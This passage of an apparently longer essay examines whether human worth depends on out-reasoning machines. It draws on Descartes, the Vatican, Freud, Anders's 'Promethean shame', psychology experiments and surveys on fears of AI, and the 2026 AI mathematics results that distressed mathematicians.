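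Aristotle came close to the first two premises. He wrote in the *Politics* that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of people, and that only people have *logos*, Greek for both speech and reason. But the later thinkers usually quoted on this subject did not accept the whole argument. René Descartes relied on the second premise and denied the third. The Catholic Church takes a similar position and also rejects the first premise. The philosopher Günther Anders described people who feel that the conclusion is true, and thought these people were wronging themselves.

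### Reason as the mark of a human being

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes gave two ways to tell people from machines that looked and moved like them. Such a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He wrote that reason, by contrast, is "a universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation.

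Descartes used the same tests on animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but he thought they never showed that they meant what they said, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs. He concluded that animals have no reason at all, not just less of it than people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his 1950 paper. The imitation game resembles that test, but Turing expected machines to pass, and he was right. Language models answer whatever people say to them, and the same model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. A follower of Descartes could reject the tests and still insist that machines lack reason, but would then have to give up Descartes's argument that parrots lack reason, which rested on the same tests.

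The third premise has come true in some fields sooner than specialists feared. In September 2026 Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, published a gloomy short story in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 2035. Two months later, according to the French magazine Revue21, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with Claude.

Christians have a different account of what makes people special, which begins with the statement in Genesis that God created them in his image. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, treats intelligence as an essential part of that image and abstract knowledge as what sets people apart from animals. The Church is firm on the third premise, holding that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". It holds that human intelligence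 belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions, relationships and openness to God, while AI reproduces only some of what human intelligence produces.

The Vatican also rejects the first premise. It holds that a person's worth comes from God, not from skills or achievements, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. When Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026, he said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" and any technical simulation of them, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

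The Church's second reply is enough to defend human dignity without the first. If an unconscious patient has full dignity without thinking, a machine that thinks cannot take any of it away. The Vatican gives a more practical reason for distinguishing human from machine intelligence, which is that people who see them as equivalent may start to value one another by the work they can do. That worry is sensible, but it is about how people might behave, and it would be just as sensible if machines did think.

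Christians traditionally ranked people below angels. Psalm 8, in the King James Version, puts man "a little lower than the angels", and Thomas Aquinas thought that angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step. Medieval Christians believed that angels had far better minds than their own, but did not conclude that people were worthless. Unlike thinking machines, though, angels were not built by people and did not compete with them for work.

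### Three blows and a fourth

In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920, first published in German in 1917), Sigmund Freud wrote that scientific research had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus took away the belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that people descend from animals. With psychoanalysis, Freud himself then taught that much of the mind is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house". He thought this last blow was the most painful.

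Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1967 article and then in a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each closed a gap that people had imagined between themselves and the rest of nature. The remaining gap was between people and their machines. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he held that people and machines differ only in degree and predicted that people would soon stop thinking of themselves as separate. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but "finally, unconvincing".

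In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2008) placed Turing fourth, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, among the thinkers who changed how people see their place in the world. He argued that people are slowly accepting that they may be "inforgs", or informational organisms, sharing a world made of information with engineered artefacts not very different from themselves. John Searle objected in The New York Review of Books that the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious exist whether or not anyone observes them, while information depends on conscious minds. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the world is made of information, but it is less help to someone whose pride is hurt, because a chess player who loses to a computer has lost even if the moves mean nothing to the computer.

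The first blow in Freud's series may not have hurt as he supposed, because the centre of the old universe was hardly a place of honour. Dante put Satan there, frozen in ice at the bottom of hell. People can also evidently give up a flattering belief about themselves without giving up their rights. Belief in equal human worth gained ground after all three blows, and the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, 89 years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

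That record offers only modest comfort about machines, because after Copernicus and Darwin people were still the best reasoners they knew of. Machines are the first things to compete with them at reasoning.

Freud told this history to explain why people rejected psychoanalysis. He wrote that the difficulty lay in people's feelings rather than their understanding, so it was "no wonder" that the Ego refused to believe him. Turing said something similar about intellectuals and their pride. But every objection, even a good one, seems to confirm this kind of explanation.

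### Ashamed of having been born

Anders was a German philosopher who fled the Nazis and spent part of the war in California. On 11 March 1942 he wrote in his diary about visiting an exhibition of new technology there with a companion he called T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started to work, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy, obsolete tools near the machines.

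Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame" and made it the subject of the first essay in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). He thought T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers had calculated every detail of the machines, while T. owed his existence to the blind and old-fashioned process of procreation. In Anders's account, the self-made man of the nineteenth century was proud to owe everything to himself, but people now wanted to be products because they thought products were better. Anders compared this to idolatry, in which people give a created thing the honour they owe its creator. In this case people are the creators, so they give machines the honour owed to themselves.

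When Anders read the diary aloud, some of his listeners thought the idea absurd, saying we should be proud of these machines because we made them. Anders asked who "we" were. He said that almost everyone meets machines as goods in a shop window, and that even a factory worker contributes only one small step. A man who sees a computer at work for the first time, he said, whispers "My God, what it can do!" rather than shouting about what fine fellows we are.

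Others said they had never seen anyone feel Promethean shame. Anders replied that people hide shame, sometimes behind bravado, and that they feel this kind in front of things, so there is usually nobody there to notice. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* identifies this as the new element, since a person can feel Promethean shame without another human or a god looking on.

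Anders also considered the reply that machines are rigid while people are adaptable and free, and that human dignity lies in this freedom. He answered that a single machine is rigid, but engineers redesign the whole stock of machines every day, while the human body has barely changed since people lived in caves. An American air force instructor had told his cadets that, for the tasks ahead, man was a "faulty construction".

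The evidence for this is thin. T. never explained himself, so the explanation is Anders's own. T. might have gone quiet for other reasons, since the United States had entered the war only three months before he saw the machines in March 1942. If bravado and embarrassment both count as signs of shame, it is also hard to say what would show that someone did not feel it. Anders warned his readers that he exaggerated on purpose to make faint things visible, as a microscope does.

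But his question about who "we" are is still relevant. On the night of 5 October 2026, OpenAI began releasing hundreds of advanced mathematical results in more than 700 papers without named authors. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, said on French radio the next day that he had wept. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. The AI had learned from the work of mathematicians, but they did not feel that the results were theirs. Revue21, which uses Anders's term for their distress, sees some injured pride in the protest but thinks it is about more than ego. Duminil-Copin also behaved differently from T. by talking about his tears on national radio.

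Anders did not think the shame was justified. He wrote that T. had adopted the machines' standards and despised himself as the machines would have if they could. The shame is evidence that T. felt inferior, but not that he was worth any less.

### A cleverer sister

Suppose Anna is an only child and the best pianist at her school. She stops being an only child when her sister is born, and some years later she is no longer the best pianist, because her sister plays better at seven than she does. She may also lose the solo at the school concert, since that goes to the best player. But she has the same claim on her parents' care as before, and they would be wrong to feed her less, however well her sister played.

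A defender of the first premise could answer that both girls are human, and that they matter equally because they belong to the most rational kind of being. But if much more rational beings arrived from another planet, torturing a child would be exactly as wrong after they landed as before. If that is right, human worth does not depend on being the most rational kind either.

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have a dignity beyond any price because they can govern themselves by a moral law, which he thought applied to every rational being, human or not. On this view, a person's dignity does not depend on reasoning better than others, so a machine that could govern itself by the moral law would have the same dignity without reducing anyone else's.

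Any such threshold seems to exclude newborn babies and people with severe dementia, which is its weakness. Ranking people by intelligence has also done great harm, even without machines that outperformed them. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded.

Other philosophers base worth on feeling. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Basing worth on feeling includes babies and explains why torture is wrong. But it gives people no special place, because animals feel too, and it leaves out a patient who will never regain consciousness. It would also include machines if they could feel, and there is no agreed test for that.

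A parent might say instead that Anna matters because she is their daughter. Relationships create special duties, but a hermit whom nobody knows or loves also has worth. People also become attached to chatbots. The Vatican holds that chatbots can only simulate a relationship, so it must judge a bond by more than how strongly one side feels it.

If people have worth because they are human, then hermits, babies and unconscious patients have it too. The philosopher Peter Singer objects that favouring one's own species just because it is one's own resembles favouring one's own race. Bernard Williams replied in his essay "The Human Prejudice" that people can favour humans without supposing that humans have special importance in the universe. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without human beings, and asked readers which side they would take.

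Williams makes loyalty to humanity respectable, but that loyalty gives only humans a reason to care about humans. The aliens and a machine would have no such reason. If God made people in his image, everyone, including the aliens, has a reason to respect them, but this argument convinces only those who believe that he did.

All of these accounts have gaps, but none of them makes human worth depend on outperforming machines. Some would also grant moral worth to machines, which could leave people with a smaller share of what they have now, even though their own worth would be unchanged. If a machine had a claim to care and its owner could make a million copies overnight, people might have to share their laws, votes and electricity with all the copies.

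### Changing what counts as intelligence

People can also protect their rank by changing the test. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched a chimpanzee strip the leaves from a twig and use it to fish for termites. Anthropologists had often defined man as the animal that makes tools. Louis Leakey, who had sent her to study the chimpanzees, responded that scientists would have to redefine "tool", redefine "man", or accept chimpanzees as human.

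In a BBC discussion about machines in January 1952, Turing remarked that once people can see how a mental process works, they stop calling it thinking. He said this might tempt one to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand".

But sometimes the test really was a bad one. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was responding to small movements of the questioner's head. Chess also turned out to be a bad test. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, though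 it could do nothing but play chess. Its win gave people good reason to conclude that chess does not require general intelligence.

In both cases a sceptic could name something the horse or the computer could not do. An objection looks more like evasion when the critic can name no such failure, or adds a requirement only after a machine has met the previous one. The requirement must also apply to people. For example, a definition of reasoning that excludes combining known methods in a new way would imply that most mathematicians seldom reason.

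Ned Block, an American philosopher, argued in 1981 that a machine might converse flawlessly and still have no intelligence. His imaginary machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Blockhead", stores a sensible reply to everything that anyone could say in a conversation of limited length, and looks up the right one. Block was right that this machine would not be intelligent, but nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^100, or 10^300, different strings of 100 words. If only one in 10^100 of these made sense, there would still be 10^200 to store, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that converses well must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers.

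The Vatican's wide definition of intelligence draws on Aquinas's 13th-century distinction between grasping a truth and reasoning towards it, so it did not originate as an evasion. The claim that AI cannot think is harder to assess, because it comes with few examples of what a machine would therefore be unable to do. One is moral discernment, which AI "cannot currently replicate", wording that allows for a later machine doing so. Most of the rest concerns having a body, a personal history and a relationship with God. A machine's performance cannot refute a definition of this kind, so the definition is little use for predicting how well a machine will perform.

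Mathematicians have also been accused of changing their standards once machines meet them. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists complained that AI companies were rushing out correct results that people could not understand. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the use of AI in the subject, later said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had not advanced mathematical understanding by a single day. This standard dates back to at least 1994, when the mathematician William Thurston argued that his profession exists to advance human understanding and not to pile up theorems. But the complaint is about how much people learned from the proof, so it does not show that Claude found the proof without reasoning.

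### What people have done with their rank

Freud wrote that people first gained power over animals and only then denied that animals could reason and claimed immortal souls for themselves. Descartes, who also denied that animals could reason, told the English philosopher Henry More in 1649 that his view was less cruel to animals than kind to people, because it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals. Kant wrote that people's ability to think of themselves as "I" raises them far above animals, which they may use as they please. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it made people crueller to one another.

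People kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food. Many defend this by saying that animals are less intelligent, but few would let a more intelligent species eat people for the same reason. If greater intelligence gives a species the right to kill others for food, people have good reason to fear being matched, because they are safe only until something more intelligent comes along. If it doesn't, people could no longer be the most intelligent and still deserve decent treatment, but they would need another justification for how they treat animals. They might say that they owe more to their own species, but machines that adopted that principle would owe more to other machines.

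## What experiments and surveys show about these fears

When Günther Anders wrote that people feel ashamed in front of machines, his only evidence was his companion's silence. Over the past decade, psychologists have shown thousands of people robots or articles about AI and recorded how their answers to questions changed. Most of this work applies social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in Britain in the 1970s to explain rivalry between groups of people.

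According to the theory, people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others and stay distinct from them. In an experiment published in 1971, Tajfel and his colleagues split Bristol schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and asked them to divide money among the other boys. The boys favoured their own group, though they did not know who else was in it. They often chose less money for their own group if that left the other group further behind.

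If people think of humanity as a group of this kind, the theory predicts how they will react to humanlike machines:

1. People believe that certain features, such as reasoning or a human face, set humanity apart.
2. They meet a machine that seems to have one of these features.
3. The line between people and machines blurs, which makes them uncomfortable. Psychologists call this discomfort distinctiveness threat.
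4. They try to restore the line by keeping the machine at a distance, denying that it really has the feature, or deciding that some other feature is what makes people human.

In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) distinguish symbolic threats, which concern a group's values and identity, from realistic threats to its jobs, resources and safety. Generous redundancy pay should ease a realistic threat but do little for a symbolic one. An android that can only sit in a chair and look human should arouse mainly the symbolic kind, because it can't take anyone's job or hurt anyone.

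Psychologists often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If *d* is 0.3, a random member of the more worried group will give a more worried answer than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

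### Robots that look or act too human

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, were among the first to test the idea directly. They showed each of 182 people photographs of one robot, which was either a plain machine such as a mechanical snake, a humanoid with a head and limbs but obvious metal parts, or an android built to pass for a person. Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence". The average rating was 2.19 for the plain machines, 2.62 for the humanoids and 3.23 for the androids. The difference between the plain machines and the androids was about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

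People also credited the androids with slightly more of a mind, but statistically only their human appearance explained the extra worry. In a second study, 51 psychology students judged that androids blurred the line between people and machines most, and this accounted for the greater damage the students expected from androids. Ferrari and colleagues compare an android to an impostor, such as a professed vegetarian who eats meat. Groups tend to treat impostors harshly because impostors weaken the meaning of membership.

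The worry was mild, however. A score of 4 was neutral, so even people who saw an android disagreed, on average, that it would do damage. The four statements also mixed the two kinds of threat, since one said the robot "will soon control humans". Of the 51 students, 49 were women, who had been more worried than men in the first study.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, measured the two kinds of threat separately and varied how independent the robots seemed instead of how they looked. Believing that the robots were autonomous made people see them as a greater threat, both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety, and made people more willing to halt robotics research. But autonomy makes a robot both more like a person and harder to control, and people may fear it for either reason. The result is therefore weaker evidence for distinctiveness threat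 than the android photographs are.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel. In the first experiment, 254 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In one version, Corion stayed off until someone switched it on. In the other, a cool breeze led Corion to switch itself on, abandon its calculations and read about wind. The second version raised readers' ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but it raised their belief that AI in general may be harmful by only about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). It did not reliably change their support for banning advanced AI.

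Another 256 people read either that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it felt nothing. The version with feelings raised the expectation of harm by a similar amount (*d* = 0.32) and also raised support for bans (*d* = 0.30). Across all four experiments, with 2,702 people, autonomy increased the sense of threat more than sentience did. People who read that Corion had feelings also took it to be more autonomous, so some of the unease about machines with feelings may be about their apparent autonomy.

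These changes are small compared with the change in how people saw Corion. A few paragraphs about an imaginary assistant may not be enough to shift views of AI that people have formed over years. The experiments also did not follow people for long enough to find out whether the effect lasted.

Gabbiadini and colleagues found a case in which perceived threats to identity and jobs seemed to matter little. They showed 138 people a short video, telling some that AI had made it and others that a person had. Some of the videos contained visible errors. People felt worse when they believed the video came from AI, whether or not it had errors. Those who felt worse were also less willing to use AI tools, but this link was explained by unease about dealing with AI rather than by a sense that it threatened their identity or jobs. With only 138 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest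 role for either threat. The researchers also measured all the reactions at the same time, so they could not establish which came first.

### Moving the line

People mostly think that machines, unlike humans, cannot feel. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities. They placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in the ability to plan and act, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. If machines take over reasoning, the ability to feel is the obvious way for people to distinguish themselves from machines.

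Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, noticed that people who talked about AI's latest successes soon turned to what it still could not do. In *The AI Effect* (2023) they tested whether news of such successes changes how people think of human beings. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed 20 attributes. Ten were ones that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A separate group of 200 people confirmed the division.

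About 800 others then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, but to the researchers' surprise, they did not rate shared ones such as logic lower. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 people, and in one of them just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they note that they collected these answers before ChatGPT became widely known, and ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

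Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, which had 240 participants, one group read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, another read that robots still had very little, and a third read nothing. The group that read about capable robots rated abilities such as planning, thought and communication as less essential to humans, at 4.65 out of 7, compared with 5.20 in the group that read about weak robots (*d* = 0.59) and 5.01 in the group that read nothing (*d* = 0.46).

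The second experiment, with 350 people, repeated the comparison between capable and weak robots and found a slightly smaller effect. Reading about capable robots also made people feel much more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring (*d* = 0.84), and this feeling explained part of the change. The importance of emotions and desires stayed the same. In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to vary the sense of threat itself by telling 330 people either that robots' behaviour proved they had agency like a human's or that it did not. The effect was about half as large (*d* ≈ 0.24). This is not a clean test of threat, because the two texts also gave people different information about what robots can do.

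After reading about AI, Santoro and Monin's participants rated the traits machines lack as more important, while the Chinese participants rated one shared trait as less important. Neither group changed its ratings of the other traits. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Machines have long had some of the shared traits in the earlier study, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, so people may already have given those traits no importance. And everyone in the second experiment read about a robot, which may have raised the importance of feeling in both groups.

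The second reason is plausible. The first is only partly convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list also included language, logic and communication, which people have long regarded as human. The wording of the questions may explain more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait was to being human, whereas Xu and colleagues asked which traits were "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). Suppose a woman thinks planning is vital to people and irrelevant to robots, then reads about ChatGPT and decides it is vital to robots too. Her answer on Xu and colleagues' scale moves towards the middle, although she thinks planning is as important to people as ever.

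The two results therefore do not clearly conflict and could come from the same defence. Social identity theory predicts that a group losing a comparison will give more weight to one it can still win. People can do this by valuing love more or logic less, and either way love becomes a larger share of what they think it means to be human. To confirm this, researchers would need to ask the same people both questions and include a group that reads nothing about machines.

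Even then, the change might not be defensive. Someone who takes "essential to being human" to mean "what sets people apart" should change their answer on learning that machines can plan. Only the evidence that a sense of threat drives the change suggests self-protection, and it is weaker than the evidence for the change itself.

People can come to see their abilities as less uniquely human without thinking less of themselves. For *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked people about their own minds before and after they read text from language models. Afterwards, people rated their own abilities to act and feel more highly, but thought these abilities less unique to humans.

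Teenagers who use AI a lot also see less difference between people and machines. Pan, Xu and Ward (2025), in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On average they rated the human capacity to feel at 8.7 out of 10 and AI's at 2.7. Heavier users gave AI higher ratings but did not give people significantly lower ones. The survey counted unlocking a phone with one's face as AI use. Using AI may have changed how teenagers saw it, or those who already saw a mind in machines may have been keener to use them.

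### Denying that the machine can do it

People can refuse to believe that the machine is any good instead of changing the definition of a human being. This response comes closest to Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of people who see relations with AI as zero-sum, meaning that whatever AI gains, people lose. This belief made AI seem a greater threat to human identity and made people more averse to it. They defended themselves by denying its competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and on tasks that people and AI share, but weaker on dangerous tasks.

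If these results hold up, Turing was right that the objection often has more to do with the objector's feelings than with machines. But Wang presented them as a conference poster in May 2026, and the abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the effect sizes, so they deserve less weight than the published experiments. Doubting a machine's competence is not always defensive, since many claims about AI have been exaggerated, and even someone with a poor motive for doubting a claim may be right.

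### How people treat one another

The Vatican fears that people who see machines as their equivalents will start to value one another by the work they can do. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found some evidence of a similar change. They showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. The dancing robot seemed to viewers to have more of a mind. Participants then rated their support for three ways of treating workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement with a wristband. Support averaged 3.04 out of 7 among those who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among those who had seen it run the course (*d* = 0.38).

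Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation, the tendency to judge two things as more alike once they seem to belong together. People still think robots have much less of a mind than humans do, so when they put the two in the same category, their view of humans drops towards their view of robots. To test this, Kim and McGill showed another 451 people the same videos and told half of them that the robot could also see infrared and X-rays. The dancing robot again led people who weren't told this to see others as less human (*d* = 0.32), but the effect reversed among those who were, presumably because a robot with X-ray vision no longer seemed at all like a person.

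In these experiments, feeling threatened by the robot did not explain the result. But across eight studies with 3,422 people in all, Chinese researchers found that those who felt threatened by robots were more inclined to treat colleagues as objects, especially when the threat was to human uniqueness. Both explanations could be true, since a person might look down on others because robots seem human or because robots seem dangerous.

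Most of Kim and McGill's participants judged imaginary workplaces a few minutes after watching a video, and on average both groups opposed the harsh policies. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that in another of their studies, people who had met an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees. The researchers did not establish whether years of talking to friendly chatbots would have a larger effect or whether people would get used to them.

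Fear of losing work to machines can turn people against immigrants. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should be laid off first. People who feared automation were also more likely to support harsh immigration policies.

### Which fears people hold

The experiments measure how fears change, not how many people have them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then researchers at the University of Cambridge, began with the stories people tell. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) they examined about 300 works, mostly from the English-speaking West, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

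| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| **Immortality:** machines help people live much longer | **Inhumanity:** people change so much that they lose their humanity |
| **Ease:** machines free people from work | **Obsolescence:** nobody needs people any more |
| **Gratification:** machines offer pleasure and company | **Alienation:** people prefer machines to one another |
| **Dominance:** machines give their owners power over others | **Uprising:** the machines turn on their owners |

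They argued that each hope becomes unstable when people lose control of the machines. Obsolescence includes the fear of lost work, and uprising is a violent form of lost control. The humbling that Turing expected has no row of its own, though obsolescence comes close. Hurt pride may be harder to build a story around, or people may be less willing to admit to it than to a fear of killer robots.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then put these eight ideas to 1,078 British adults. They reported in *"Scary Robots"* (2019) that only two, ease and immortality, produced more excitement than concern. The survey came before ChatGPT, and a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

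Fears also depend on the job a machine would do. For *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2024), Mengchen Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, carers, religious workers and journalists. People generally feared AI judges most and AI journalists least. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

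Dong and colleagues could predict much of this from whether people thought a job needed qualities, such as fairness or warmth, that AI could not have. People feared AI more in those jobs. Distinctiveness threat would suggest the opposite, with the most fear where machines come closest to people. But the two studies concern different harms. Someone imagining an AI judge is thinking about being on trial, where a cold or unfair machine could do real harm, while Ferrari and colleagues asked about damage to humanity. The same machine can therefore threaten people's sense of being special and still lack the qualities they want in a judge.

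Most Americans fear that AI will take away work. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years, and 64% said fewer. A year later, 71% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". That outcome is much worse than a fall in the number of jobs, but people can be concerned about it without expecting it.

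The word "control" is also ambiguous in polls. In the same Pew survey, 55% of respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That could mean being able to turn off a chatbot, which has little to do with humanity losing control of its future.

Answers about extinction vary most with the wording. Pauketat and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. That year, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to wipe out humanity, and 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible because someone can think that AI is likely to cause extinction and that nuclear war is more likely to. Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. In 2025, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause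 the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned.

Majorities of Americans also back strict policies, such as holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and giving the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. But a person might support the public stake just for a share of the money, without fearing AI.

A survey can't settle whether a fear is justified. Many American parents worry that strangers will poison their children's Halloween sweets, but the sociologist Joel Best, who has studied such reports since the 1980s, has not confirmed any case of a stranger killing or seriously injuring a child that way. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was harming workers' lungs. Few people shared her fear, and Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. Public opinion is better evidence about matters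 people can see for themselves. Translators can tell whether they are losing clients, but they can't observe in the same way whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

People who build AI also expect more from it than the public does. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares surveys of its own staff and of US adults in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

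This gap is in expectations rather than fear, but the two are related. Someone who doubts that machines will ever make such discoveries has less reason to worry about being surpassed, and that doubt may be the only reason they are calm. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they are not a neutral group, because people who expect little from AI seldom take jobs there.

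## Whether people lose their purpose when machines do the work better

Many mathematicians were still calm about AI in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 of them at their international congress in Philadelphia, where a fair number expected AI to keep complementing human talent. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that mathematicians would supply new theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details. "The joy we get from studying math will not change," he said. But Jacob Tsimerman, another new medalist, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' work very soon, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

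By the end of November, events had mostly gone Tsimerman's way. Mathematics is therefore the best test so far of the fear that people will run out of things worth the effort of doing, a fear they can have even with a secure income and a firm belief in human worth.

### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* recalls that the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time. Over the next 26 years people solved one of them.

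On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a second problem, Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a letter that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. They wrote that solving a famous problem had been a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies were using these problems to test their models, and the signatories feared that turning out "true/false" statements ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They also wrote that AI could deepen the study of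 mathematics. Deng signed the letter, so he had either changed his mind since July or saw no conflict with his earlier view. Within five days the letter had more than 7,200 signatures.

On the evening of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group counts as one result, the total is about 46 days, excluding failed attempts. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics among those solved, and notes that three manuscripts soon disappeared from the collection.

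A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its models on mathematics to improve them.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In October, Tao had thought a solution unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

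Revue21 reports that Cédric Villani, a medallist who signed the letter, had described the mood in September as that of the end of history. Alpöge, by contrast, has spoken of a dawn.

### What mathematicians said they had lost

Four mathematicians had recently founded a blog called Proofs and Prompts as a public forum on AI in their subject. After the October release, people posted testimonies there, well over a hundred by the middle of the month. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) compares the collection to a book of condolence. People who feel bereaved are more likely to write there than people who feel fine, so the testimonies are poor evidence of how common the grief is, though much better evidence of what it is about.

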